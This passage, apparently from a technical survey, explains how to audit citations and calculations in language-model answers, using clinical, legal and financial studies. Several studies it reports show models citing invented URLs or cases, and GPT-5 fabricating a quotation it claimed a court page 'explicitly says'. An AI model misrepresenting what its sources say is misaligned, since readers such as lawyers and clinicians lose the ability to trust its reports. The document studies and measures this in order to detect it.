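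FActScore's method was developed for biographies, and it splits conversational sentences into pieces such as "Your concerns are about tetanus", which no medical source could confirm. VeriScore extracts only the claims it classifies as verifiable and keeps their necessary modifiers, so its pieces are closer to whole sentences. But it misses many verifiable claims, and its average excludes the 44 answers from which it extracted none.

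A middle course is to keep a statement whole but score its parts. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) treats "France has a population of 64.5 million" as a core fact, and "2026" and "excluding overseas departments" as qualifiers. If only the year is wrong, the statement scores 2/3 instead of zero. With the paper's main model, this lowered the average gap with human scores on 157 biographies from 9.2 percentage points to 8.2. The human scores were themselves shares of atomic facts, so the comparison favours small units. Partial credit may also be too generous in finance, where a revenue figure for the wrong year is usually simply wrong.

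It is less clear that splitting makes a checker more accurate. In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) found that splitting Wikipedia sentences with FActScore's method raised a weak checker's balanced accuracy from 54.8% to 56.9%, but lowered a stronger checker's from 80.0% to 71.1%. Strong checkers could already handle the whole sentence, so splitting mostly added errors. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern with newer models, getting better overall results by checking short claims whole than with any of three splitting methods. *MiniCheck* (2024) also found no consistent gain from splitting, which multiplied the cost by two to four.

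The evidence each piece gets may be part of the explanation. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting helped when each piece had its own matching evidence, but made almost no difference when the pieces shared the evidence for the whole claim. *CREDENCE* (2026) still makes a good argument for splitting, which is that strong support for two parts of a sentence can hide a contradiction of the third. For an audit, splitting also shows which part failed and what kind of check it needed, so it can be worth doing even without a gain in accuracy.

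### Conditions and comparisons

Pieces that are too small lose their conditions. In the study by Huang and colleagues, one medical answer included the statement that a patient's doctors might suggest a specialist if the tests were rare. FActScore's method produced "The tests are rare", a claim that wasn't in the answer, and "They may recommend that you see a specialist", which leaves out the condition. Such general pieces often pass because many documents seem to support them. Similarly, a legal answer that says a tenant may withhold rent after giving written notice could be reduced to "A tenant may withhold rent", which changes the advice by omitting the notice requirement.

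Splitting an answer can remove its comparisons. "A's margin was higher than B's, at 12% against 9%" easily becomes two pieces, one for each margin. Both may be right, but checking them separately doesn't show whether the margins are comparable. Hu and colleagues list missing comparative and causal relations among the errors that splitting introduces.

Numerical comparisons were among the hardest claims to check in *QuanTemp* (2024), a benchmark of real claims about numbers, although splitting claims considerably improved results across the benchmark. But *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that splitting lowered accuracy for models that make several attempts at a numerical claim, because some of the sub-questions drew them away from the central fact. It therefore seems safest to split out the figures but keep the comparison as its own clause, linked to the clauses it compares.

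### Four sorts of clause

After splitting the answer into clauses, the auditor sorts them into four kinds to decide what each one needs. A reported clause repeats what a source states. A computed clause gives a number calculated from the sources. An inferred clause states a conclusion, such as a cause or a comparison. The fourth kind depends on applying a definition or rule to the case.

| Sort | Example | Evidence | Reasoning | Knowledge |
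|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | Revenue was 100 last year | The passage | None | Only if a term has several meanings |
| Computed | Revenue grew by 25% | Passages for the inputs | The calculation | The formula, if there are several |
| Inferred | Higher prices caused the growth | Passages for the premises | The inference | Any rule the inference uses |
| Rests on a definition or rule | A patient at 135/85 has hypertension | The blood pressure reading | How the rule fits the case | The guideline's threshold |

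One clause can need all three attributions, as Company A's debt-to-equity ratio does, so an auditor can check each clause for all three. A clause needs an attribution to evidence if it depends on facts about this case, to reasoning if it goes beyond what the sources state, and to knowledge if a different definition or rule would change it.

*EVIDENCELENS* (Gu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest precedent, a prototype for auditing financial answers. The prototype labels each claim as a value, comparison, trend or explanation, and looks for different evidence for each type. A value needs a matching number, a trend needs evidence of the same direction, and an explanation needs a passage that gives the reason. In one case, an answer says a company's operating margin improved, mainly through efficiency, and that one-off items were not a major contributor. A table and a chart support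 the improvement, but a footnote on an asset sale contradicts the claim about one-off items. Gu and colleagues have not yet tested the prototype with analysts. It also has no label for definitions, so it could miss a dispute about what "operating margin" includes.

Not every statement needs a citation. The annotation guidelines of Xu and colleagues use the number 0 to mark the model's own knowledge, meaning facts that don't appear in the question, the retrieved passages or the rest of the response, and can't reasonably be inferred from them. In an audit, a 0 would be a reason to ask for a definition or a source. The number of citations in an answer is a poor guide to whether its important clauses have one. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) warns that an answer can contain several citations but none for the fact the user asked about.

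### Which clauses a citation covers

A citation often follows several sentences, and the answer rarely shows how many of them it is meant to support. In *Verifiable by Construction*, a study of clinical answers with quotations, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) handle this with an attribution window of size *k*. Each citation covers the *k* claim sentences before it, skipping sentences that make no claim and stopping at the previous citation. If an answer has three claim sentences followed by one citation, coverage is 1/3 with a window of 1 and full with a window of 3.

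The choice can change which model looks better.

| Model | Window of 1 | Window of 2 | Window of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 49.6% | 71.9% | 83.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 78.8% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-4.1-mini tends to put its citations at the end of an answer, so its coverage is far lower than Claude Haiku 4.5's with the narrowest of these windows but higher with the widest. GPT-5-mini has complete coverage at every width.

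A wider window only assigns more sentences to a citation. If the cited passage is unrelated to those sentences, the next check will mark their clauses as unsupported when the original fault was a missing citation. A sensible procedure is to start with a window of 1, then try the next citation for any clause that still lacks one before calling the clause unsourced.

### Clauses that never get a score

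The filter also affects coverage, which is the share of the remaining clauses that have a citation. In the same clinical study, the filter kept 658 of Claude Opus 5's 674 sentences but only 345 of Claude Haiku 4.5's 792. Zhang and colleagues explain that Haiku often put its evidence where the citation markers go, so little text was left once the program removed the markers. Of the 345 remaining claims, 258 had a citation, which gives the 74.8% in the table. If 100 of the 447 discarded sentences were actually claims without a citation, counting them would lower coverage to 58%.

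A filter can drop sentences that contain factual claims or keep sentences that contain none. Metropolitansky and Larson's annotators found a factual claim in 63% of the sentences in their sample. VeriScore extracted something from only 68% of the sentences with a claim, so errors in the rest could not affect its score. Another method, DnD, extracted something from 97% of the sentences without a claim, which adds pieces that nobody can check to the score's denominator.

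Repeated pieces also distort the rate. Liu and colleagues give the example of a sentence about Ronaldo playing for Corinthians and winning two trophies there. Their method attaches the club to each trophy, which makes four units out of three facts. If the club were wrong and both trophies right, the rate would be 2/4 with the repeat and 2/3 without it. Anyone who publishes such a rate should also give the number of sentences in the answer, the number of clauses kept and the number removed as duplicates.

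### The debt-to-equity answer

Suppose the answer about companies A and B reads: "Company A has long-term borrowings of 800, short-term borrowings of 200 and equity of 1,000, so its debt-to-equity ratio is 1.0. Company B, with liabilities of 1,500 and the same equity, is at 1.5 and therefore has more debt relative to equity." This answer splits into five clauses, with the restored words in brackets.

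| Clause | Sort | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Company A has long-term borrowings of 800, short-term borrowings of 200 and equity of 1,000 | Reported | Three balance-sheet lines |
| 2. [Company A's] debt-to-equity ratio is 1.0 | Computed, using a definition | Clause 1; (800 + 200) / 1,000; "borrowings over equity" |
| 3. Company B has liabilities of 1,500 and equity of [1,000] | Reported | Two balance-sheet lines |
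| 4. [Company B's debt-to-equity ratio] is 1.5 | Computed, using a definition | Clause 3; 1,500 / 1,000; "total liabilities over equity" |
| 5. [Company B] has more debt relative to equity [than Company A] | Inferred | Clauses 2 and 4; 1.5 > 1.0; the rule that both ratios must use the same definition |

The first four clauses pass if the checker accepts the definition given with each ratio. The fifth fails, so the answer scores 4/5, or 80%. If the splitter made each balance-sheet figure a separate clause, there would be eight clauses (five figures, two ratios and the comparison), and the score would rise to 7/8, or 87.5%. If the splitter left out the comparison because the two ratios seemed to cover it, the answer would score 100%, even though the comparison is what the user asked for.

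## Checking whether the cited passage supports the clause

After splitting an answer into clauses, an auditor checks four things about each citation, in this order: that the source exists, that it contains any words the answer quotes from it, that the passage supports the clause, and that it supports the clause as strongly as the answer states it. This order saves work because a program can do most of the first two checks, and nobody needs to judge whether a nonexistent source supports a clause.

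### Whether the source exists

To check that a cited web page exists, a program requests its address. If the request fails, the program can look for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. A saved copy means the page was real and has since gone offline. If there is no copy, the model probably made up the address.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* gives results for ten models and research agents that are no longer current. Between 5% and 18% of the URLs they cited didn't work, and between 3% and 13% also had no archived copy. The paper calls the second range a lower bound on invented URLs, but it could also be too high, because a real page that went offline without being archived counts as invented.

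Dead links are fairly easy to repair. When three models could test their own links and replace the broken ones, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper also classes 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final links as probably invented, which seems inconsistent with a total of 0.6%, but either figure is a large improvement. The tool helps only if the model acts on the results. GPT-5 nano ran the test and then proposed the same dead links again.

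Checking a legal citation means looking it up in a database of court decisions and confirming that the case name and the reference belong together. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, give the example of "995 F.2d 348", a real reference to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* that appeared with a different case name. They had eight successive default ChatGPT models draft documents from the same 92 prompts. The share of citations that failed this test fell from around 25% for early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for a GPT-4o release of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1.

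A citation missing from one database may still be correct, so a failed lookup is only a reason to check other sources. Liu and colleagues' test set contains 132 correct citations that return no results in CourtListener, a free database with incomplete coverage. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as false. GPT-5 flagged 25.0% and confirmed 40 of the others through web searches and other sources.

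For models that can search the web, made-up sources are now a smaller problem than real sources that don't support the claim. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models for answers with citations in *HALLUHARD*, and had an automatic judge fetch the full text of the sources. The judge decided separately whether each source existed as described and whether it supported what the model attributed to it. For example, one model cited SimpleQA, a real test, as covering "time-sensitive knowledge", but its designers had required answers that do not change over time. The table gives the failure rates on research questions.

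| Model | Source missing or misdescribed | Content not supported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Web search removed more than three quarters of the source failures for both models, but only 30% of GPT-5.2's content failures and 65% of Claude's. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found. Claude also cited encyclopaedic pages more often and research papers less often, so its lower failure rate may be partly due to easier sources. The judge agreed with human annotators on 87.9% of the content decisions, while the two annotators agreed with each other on 92.5%.

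### Whether the source contains the quoted words

A quotation is easy to check because a program can search the source for it. In their study of clinical answers, Zhang and colleagues accepted a quotation if it matched the cited section character for character, apart from differences in capitals, spacing, dashes and reference marks. They also accepted a quotation with an ellipsis if at least two pieces of ten characters or more appeared in the section in the same order.

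The ellipsis rule can accept a quotation that reverses the meaning of its source. If a guideline contained the sentence "Low-dose aspirin is not recommended for adults over 70", the quotation "Low-dose aspirin … recommended for adults over 70" would pass. Few quotations in the study relied on an ellipsis (7.3% for one model and 2.1% or less for the rest), so this can't have changed the results much. But an auditor who allows ellipses should check the omitted words.

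Most current models copy accurately. All 1,065 of Claude Opus 5's quotations passed, and eleven of the fourteen models had pass rates of at least 94%. The other three, all small models, were GLM-4.7 Flash (78.8%), Claude Haiku 4.5 (69.0%) and GPT-4.1 mini (66.2%).

Searching for the quoted words is more dependable than asking a language model to compare them. Liu and colleagues created misquotations by swapping one or two words for synonyms, so that a dispute that "falls within those carve-outs" became one that "resides within those exclusions". GPT-5, with search tools, caught 95.2% of these, while weaker models caught about half. A text search would catch every one if it had the full text of the decision, but 19.9% of the court opinions that the systems retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers.

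### Citation recall and precision

Once the checker has the passage, the next step is to test whether it supports the clause. A common way to score this comes from ALCE, a benchmark introduced in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023). ALCE uses an entailment model to test whether the cited passages provide enough support, so it doesn't need the annotator's list that FINLFQA's evidence score compares a model's citations with.

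Citation recall is the average score across sentences. A sentence scores 1 if it has at least one citation and its cited passages, joined together, entail it. Otherwise it scores 0.

Citation precision is the average score across citations. A citation scores 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. A citation is irrelevant if its passage doesn't entail the sentence on its own and the other cited passages together do.

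Take an invented answer with three sentences and five citations.

| Sentence | Cited passages | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue rose from 80 to 100. | [1] gives 80 for the earlier year; [2] gives 100 for the later year | 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Operating costs were 70. | [3] gives costs of 70; [4] describes the company's offices | 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Revenue rose because prices did. | [5] reports that prices rose | 0 | 0 |

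Recall is 2/3, or 67%, and precision is 3/5, or 60%. Neither revenue passage alone entails the first sentence, but removing either would leave it unsupported, so both count. Passage 4 adds nothing to passage 3.

Using both scores makes it harder for a model to score well by citing too much or too little. A model could raise its recall by attaching every passage to every sentence, but most of those citations would be irrelevant, so its precision would fall sharply. A sentence with no citation lowers recall but doesn't affect precision.

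Both scores are all or nothing for each sentence. Passage 5 supports part of the third sentence, that prices rose, but it scores the same as an unrelated passage. An auditor would want to know the difference, because the sentence needs a better source for only one of its parts.

### Entailment models and LLM judges as checkers

Most entailment models also distinguish a passage that contradicts a clause from one that merely fails to support it. They need little compute and give the same result every time. But they can process only a limited amount of text, and their training examples are often much shorter than the passages in real documents. An LLM judge can process longer passages and make finer distinctions, but it needs more compute and may give a different verdict on a second run.

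People often pick an automatic scorer because it did well on someone else's data. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, a June 2026 audit, tested this practice by comparing eight scorers with human judgements of whether evidence supported a generated sentence. The measure is AUROC, the chance that a scorer ranks a randomly chosen supported sentence above a randomly chosen unsupported one. A perfect scorer gets 1, and random scoring gets 0.5 on average. The table shows four of the eight scorers.

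| Dataset | Shared words | BERTScore | General entailment model | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| LFQA | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| ExpertQA | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| HAGRID | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

The general entailment model was the best of the eight on AttributedQA, a set of short factual claims. On LFQA, a set of long answers, it was close to chance and did far worse than a program that counts the words a sentence shares with its evidence. The same model was also the best on HAGRID, which has long answers too, so answer length alone doesn't explain the poor result. The length of the evidence may be part of the cause, since the evidence in HAGRID consists of short quotations while passages in LFQA run to about 320 words. But doubling the amount of text the model could process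 made no difference. An entailment model with different training reached 0.72 on LFQA, which suggests that the weakness lies more in the first model than in the method as a whole.

MiniCheck, which was built to check claims against documents, was the safest single choice among the eight scorers. On average it came within 0.044 of the best scorer for each of the first four datasets. Picking the scorer with the best average on three of those datasets and applying it to the fourth did much worse, falling short of the best by an average of 0.172.

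Claude Opus 4.8, used as a judge, scored between 0.73 and 0.92 on the same four datasets, with no collapse on LFQA. It cost about a hundred times as much, and 15% of its responses contained no valid score. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 also labeled 160 sentences independently. They agreed with each other at a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, but with human labels at only about 0.47. Judges from different companies can therefore make the same mistakes, so their agreement is a poor substitute for having people label a sample of the answers in question.

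### Quotations in clinical answers

In a September 2026 study, Zhang and colleagues tracked claims through each stage from citation to full support. They used 222 questions that GPT-4o mini wrote from four guidelines on blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes and the prevention of heart disease. Fourteen models received the same relevant sections for each question and had to follow every clinical claim with a short verbatim quotation. After the program checked the quotations, an LLM judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read the question, the claim and its quotations and decided whether the quotations supported all, some or none of the claim.

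The table shows seven of the models. Each figure is a share of all of that model's claims, so the figures in a row can only fall from left to right until the last column.

| Model | Has a citation | Has a verbatim quotation | At least partly supported | Fully supported | Fully supported after a search for better quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 100.0% | 99.1% | 98.9% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
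| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.8% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 97.7% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 98.5% | 97.9% | 97.3% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 56.5% | 47.0% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 49.6% | 36.3% | 31.8% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

GPT-5 mini fully supported 78.3% of its claims, the highest rate. Opus 5 gave a verbatim quotation for 98.0% of its claims but fully supported only 37.1% of them. In two further runs, the rate of full support was about 43% for Opus 5 and 80% to 82% for GPT-5 mini, so the main results slightly understate both rates, but the gap between the models is real.

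Most of the small models' claims fail the early checks because the models leave out citations or misquote. Almost all claims from Opus 5 and Kimi K3 reach the last check, where nearly two thirds fail because the cited passage only partly supports them. For Opus 5, the judge found full support for 244 of the 645 claims with a genuine quotation, partial support for 399, and no support for 2.

Of the 401 claims that their quotations did not fully support, 347 contain a detail that the quotation leaves out. For example, Opus 5 claimed that a patient should be told about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day, "started from 12 weeks' gestation", to reduce her risk of pre-eclampsia. The quotation covers the drug, the dose and the purpose, but not when to start.

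Partial support is common partly because full support requires the quotation to support every detail in the sentence. If a sentence has five details and each has an independent 90% chance of appearing in the quotation, all five appear only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Opus 5 writes long sentences, and its quotations fully supported 59.3% of its claims under 25 words but only 28.1% of those with 35 words or more.

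Claim length explains only a small part of the gap between models. If Opus 5 had GPT-5.4's mix of short and long claims but kept its own success rate for each length, it would have fully supported about 45% of its quoted claims instead of 37.8%, compared with 76.9% for GPT-5.4. The amount of text quoted doesn't explain the gap either. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash both quoted about 1.2 characters for each character of the claim, yet Gemini's quotations fully supported about twice as large a share of its claims. Opus 5 seems to choose a passage that fits the main point and then write a sentence that also draws on several other passages.

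The last column of the table supports this explanation. For claims with a missing detail, DeepSeek V4 Flash searched the sections that the answering model had received for text that would support the whole claim. It found such text for 316 of Opus 5's claims, which raised the rate of full support from 37.1% to 85.1%. Most of the missing details were therefore in the guidelines, but Opus 5 had failed to quote them. A clinician reading the answer would still have to open the guideline to find out when the aspirin should start, which the quotation was meant to make unnecessary.

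That leaves 98 of Opus 5's 658 claims. From the published counts, 13 had no genuine quotation, 31 contained a detail that the search didn't find, and 54 overstated the quotation in another way, such as by turning a weak recommendation into a strong one or applying it to more patients than it covered. The search covered only missing details, so it could not show that these 54 were supported.

DeepSeek V4 Flash had several roles in this study, including judging support and being one of the fourteen models tested. But its support verdicts agreed well with those of two of the study's authors on a sample of 70 claims (kappa of 0.86 and 0.81), and using GPT-5 mini as the judge changed Opus 5's share of fully supported quoted claims by only about one point. Explicitly asking for quotations that covered every point improved support for most models but did not close the gap, so some of the shortfall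 comes from the wording of the prompt. All the questions came from sections of the guidelines, which makes this close to the best case. A system could do worse on questions its documents don't cover.

### The right case and the wrong page

In the clinical study, the judge usually saw a passage that was at least partly relevant. Legal citations allow a sharper test of whether a checker reads the passage or merely recognises its subject, because lawyers cite a particular page of a decision. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, altered real citations from US court opinions and briefs, replacing the whole case in some and only the page number in others. Fourteen model configurations then received the paragraph and the text of the cited page, and judged whether the citation supported the point.

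The models caught at least 93% of the citations to a randomly chosen case. When only the page was wrong, they accepted between 39.4% and 63.5% of the citations in court opinions, and between 17.3% and 48.5% of those in briefs. GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning still accepted about 40% of the wrong pages in opinions.

One example concerns a rule that courts must read a company's statements in context. The correct citation is to page 364 of a decision about a Trump casino, and Verma changed it to page 371, which describes competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and supplied a sentence about context that it claimed the page "explicitly says", but the sentence isn't on that page. GPT-5 invented a similar justification for about two thirds of the errors it missed, which could easily reassure a lawyer reading the verdict.

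A text search before the judging step would have caught many of these errors. Most of the citations with a wrong page included quoted words, and in 92% of the ones GPT-5 missed, those words were nowhere on the cited page.

Verma also tried a stricter prompt, telling the models to look for quoted words and not to accept a page just because it was on the same topic. With this prompt, the models caught more errors but also flagged more valid citations. On court opinions, GPT-5 caught 68.8% of wrong pages, up from 55.5%, and flagged 16.9% of valid citations, up from 11.6%.

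Those false-alarm rates matter more than they may appear to, because most citations in a real document are probably valid. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 citations point to the wrong page. GPT-5 with the stricter prompt would catch about 34 of them but flag about 161 valid ones, so only about one flag in six would be correct. Claude Opus 4.6, the most cautious model, would catch about 26 and flag 48 valid ones. The models may be a little better than this, since some of the altered pages could support the point by chance. Legal analysts who labelled a small sample agreed with the intended labels 84% to 88% of the time.

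Checkers do much better in *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026). Seven models each read a full decision of New York's highest court and classified short claims about it as supported, contradicted or absent. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 97% of the time. The claims were synthetic, and Gemini 3 Flash appears to have written them, which may have made the test easier for it. The models also had a whole decision to search, whereas Verma's had to reject a page from the right case.

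The errors in the two studies nevertheless have something in common. Across the seven models, 4.3% of contradicted claims passed as supported, compared with 15.4% of claims absent from the text. A checker can identify a contradiction from a single sentence, but it has to read the whole text to confirm that a claim is absent.

Some of the "absent" claims are debatable. One describes an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident", but the decision gives only the number of the traffic law section that the defendant broke. That section does concern leaving the scene of an accident, and most models marked the claim as supported. Demir and Canbaz count this as an error because the description isn't in the decision, though a reader who knows the statute would probably accept the claim. The most useful verdict for an auditor would be that the clause also needs a knowledge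 attribution, namely the text of the statute.

Both of these studies gave the checker the source, but Liu and colleagues tested systems that had to find it. Their benchmark contains 1,300 short legal texts, mostly excerpts from appeal briefs filed before 2022, with five types of inserted error: cases that don't exist, mismatched names, wrong pages, altered quotations and misstated holdings. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, achieved the best F1, 68.8%, using Opus 4.8, with 76.1% precision and 62.8% recall. GPT-5 with a purpose-built search program had a recall of 84.4% but a precision of only 40.8%, for an F1 of 55.0%. A law firm checking its own brief might still prefer GPT-5, because a false alarm takes only minutes to check and a missed error could bring a penalty from the court.

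GPT-5 caught 83.2% of the misstated holdings but only 52.8% of the wrong pages. Its weakness on page numbers in this test was partly due to limited access, since many decisions have official page numbers only in paid databases such as Westlaw. The systems also found more than ten mistakes that the lawyers had made in the original briefs.

### Claims that are stronger than their source

A cited passage can address the same point as the clause but be too weak to support it. *Relevant Is Not Warranted* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ForceBench, a test for this problem, and distinguishes five ways a claim can go beyond what its source supports.

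| What changes | What the source supports | The stronger claim |
|---|---|---|
| Relation | A drug is associated with a side effect | The drug causes the side effect |
| Certainty | Men may have been more susceptible to a plague | Men were more susceptible |
| Scope | A result for children with prolonged seizures | The same result for patients in general |
| Time | A forecast, or a figure for a past date | A current fact |
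| Number | Each Ebola case infects about 1.5 to 2.0 other people | Each case infects 2.0 |

Each item in ForceBench has a passage, a claim the passage supports, and a slightly stronger version of that claim. The checker scores each claim separately against the passage and fails the item if the stronger claim gets an equal or higher score. This avoids having to agree on how much support is enough, because the score only has to fall when the claim goes further than the evidence.

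Four LLM judges (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 Flash) scored 198 such pairs. When the prompt simply asked whether the passage supported the claim, they failed on 47.2% of the pairs. When it asked whether the claim was stronger than the evidence, they failed on 24.5%. Naming the five kinds of overstatement in the prompt did not change that rate, and a prompt with irrelevant criteria had a failure rate of 50.9%, so the improvement came from asking about strength at all.

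These rates count ties as failures. The strength prompt allows only a pass or a fail for each claim, so a judge can get a pair wrong by giving both claims the same score or by reversing them, passing the stronger claim and failing the weaker one. The average difference between the two scores was 0.754, almost exactly the share of pairs that the judges got right (598 of 792), so only about one pair can have been reversed. Nearly all the failures were therefore ties, apart from any unusable responses. In a tie, the judge either passed both claims and missed an overstatement, or failed both and rejected a sound claim. An auditor would worry more about missed overstatements, but the two headline measures don't distinguish between these kinds of tie.

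The way ties are counted also explains why a program that counts shared words failed on only 32.8% of the pairs, fewer than the LLM judges with the ordinary question. Its scores are fine-grained and seldom tie, so a tiny difference in wording is enough for it to pass. Another program, which checked whether words such as "may" had been removed or a range had been replaced with a single number, failed on 23.2%. It did about as well as the judges with the better prompt, but Wang and colleagues designed its rules around the same five categories, and it still failed on 43.6% of the pairs about time. A list of warning words is easy to add to an LLM judge, but it would be risky to use the list alone.

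ForceBench contains only pairs that its designers selected as difficult, so it doesn't show how often real answers overstate their sources. The clinical study gives a rough estimate: among claims with a genuine quotation, 8.4% of those from Opus 5 (54 claims) and 5.3% of those from GPT-5 mini were overstated. Overstatements were much less common than missing details, but readers usually go back to the guideline when a detail is missing, and they may not when an answer has changed "should" to "must".

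### What a passed check leaves unknown

A clause can pass all four checks and still rely on a source that is no longer valid. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an outdated guideline, which would fully support an answer that no doctor should now follow. The same can happen with a court decision that a later court has overruled. CourtListener has no information on whether a decision is still good law, so a system that relies on it could confirm the case, the page and the quotation without detecting that the rule has changed.

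The checks also cover only the passages the answer cites. They can miss a correct number attached to the wrong company or year if the clause no longer names that company or year. They cannot show whether the model used the passage to write the answer or found it afterwards.

In the answer about companies A and B, the clauses that report balance-sheet figures would pass every check. No passage contains the two ratios or the comparison, so a strict checker would mark all three as unsupported. A more lenient LLM judge might do the divisions itself and pass the ratios, and perhaps the comparison too. The auditor would then have a verdict on the three clauses without knowing which calculation the judge had done, or whether it had detected that the two ratios define debt differently.

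## Checking calculations and other reasoning steps

To check Company A's debt-to-equity ratio of 1.0, an auditor has to redo the calculation, and a computer can do that exactly. A person or a model has to judge other inferences, such as the step from a patient's symptoms to a diagnosis, and those judgements are much less dependable.

### Rerunning a calculation

The auditor starts by writing the calculation as a short program in which every input has a name. For A's ratio, with the figures in millions of dollars, the program could be:

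```python
a_long_term_borrowings = 800
a_short_term_borrowings = 200
a_equity = 1000
ratio = (a_long_term_borrowings + a_short_term_borrowings) / a_equity
```

Running the code gives 1.0, which the auditor compares with the number in the clause. FINLFQA's code score omits this comparison and counts only whether a program runs.

The comparison needs a rule for rounding. A stated ratio of 1.0 has one decimal place, so it agrees with any result between 0.95 and 1.05. *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026), a system for checking claims about company filings, similarly allows a difference of half a unit in the last digit the filing reports. For the water utility CWT, which reports in thousands of dollars, this would allow an error of $500 in total assets, compared with $43 million under FINLFQA's 1% tolerance.

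A tolerance of half a unit can be too strict if the inputs are also rounded. Suppose two costs of 34.4 and 27.4 million add up to 61.8 million. A filing in whole millions would show 34, 27 and 62. A program that adds the printed costs gets 61 and rejects the filing's own total, so the auditor should allow another half unit for each input. Rounding matters most when a calculation subtracts two similar numbers. The FINLFQA answer about the bank EBC gives a fall of 0.2 percentage points, from 3.1% to 2.9%, but the true fall could be between 0.1 and 0.3.

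The program should also convert its inputs to a common unit and give the result in the unit the question asks for. Some scoring rules ignore units. The one in *Generalizing Numerical Reasoning in Table Data through Operation Sketches and Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) removes words such as "million" and "k" before comparing two answers, so $3 million would match $3k. *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter checker for financial agents' answers. It rejects an answer in the filing's own units if the question asked for billions, and a result multiplied by 100 if the question didn't ask for a percentage.

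Finally, the result has to agree with the text around it. In the data Guan and colleagues studied, one agent calculated the effect of lower interest rates on Citibank's pension expense as −27 + 21 = −6, but then reported an increase of $6 million.

If an answer comes without a program, a second model can write one from the reasoning in the text. In *FinanceReasoning* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning into Python, ignoring R1's own results. This corrected 91.7% of the calculation errors.

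Asking a model to check its own calculation seems to help much less. In *FinExam-10K* (2026), a model reviewed the sign, units and size of its results on 369 hard multiple-choice questions after its programs had run. It changed 47 answers, of which 11 went from wrong to right and 10 from right to wrong. The other 26 presumably went from one wrong answer to another.

### Matching the value and matching the program

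A benchmark with reference answers can check either a model's final value or the program that computes it. In financial question answering, this distinction goes back to *FinQA* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021). Finance professionals wrote its 8,281 questions about earnings reports, each with a program that gives the answer. Execution accuracy is the share of questions on which a model's program returns the reference value. Program accuracy is the share on which the model's program is mathematically equivalent to the reference program. The evaluation tests this by replacing the inputs with symbols, so a + b counts as the same program as b + a.

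Execution accuracy overestimates how often a model's programs are correct, because a wrong program can return the right value. Suppose a company's revenue rose from 80 to 100 and its operating profit was 25. Revenue growth is (100 − 80) / 80, or 25%. Operating margin is 25 / 100, which is also 25%. A model that calculated the margin when the question asked for growth would get full marks for the value, but comparing its program with the reference program would reveal the mistake.

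Even the second comparison can miss a program that uses the wrong company's data. Companies A and B both have equity of 1,000, so a program that divided A's borrowings by B's equity would still return 1.0. If the program contained only numbers, it would be (800 + 200) / 1000, identical to the correct one. An auditor could find the error only from the names of the inputs, which is a good reason to require them.

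Program accuracy is too harsh in other cases because a question can have several correct programs, as Chen and colleagues recognised. In the Apple accounts that Hall and colleagues use as an example, operating expenses (in millions of dollars) can be calculated by adding research costs to selling and administrative costs, 34,550 + 27,601 = 62,151. Subtracting operating income from gross profit, 195,201 − 133,050, gives the same total. Both methods are valid, but they use different inputs, so a program comparison would reject the one the annotator had not chosen. Two finance professionals who answered 200 FinQA questions averaged 91.2% for values and 87.5% for programs, and alternative methods may explain some of the difference.

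### Building the formula without the answer

Outside a benchmark, an auditor has no reference program to compare with, so VeriFin builds its own calculation without using the answer it is checking.

In VeriFin, a language model first reads the question and proposes the figures and formula needed to answer it. VeriFin then takes the figures from the company's XBRL data, a version of the filing in which the company tags each number with its meaning, period and unit. The formula must come from the question, from the filing's record of which lines add up to which totals, from a registry of standard definitions, or from a definition in the filing's text. If VeriFin can't establish a figure or the formula, it abstains.

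For a question about Apple's operating expenses in fiscal 2025, the filing declares that the total is the sum of the two costs above. For a stated answer *v*, the system then checks whether these four statements can all be true:

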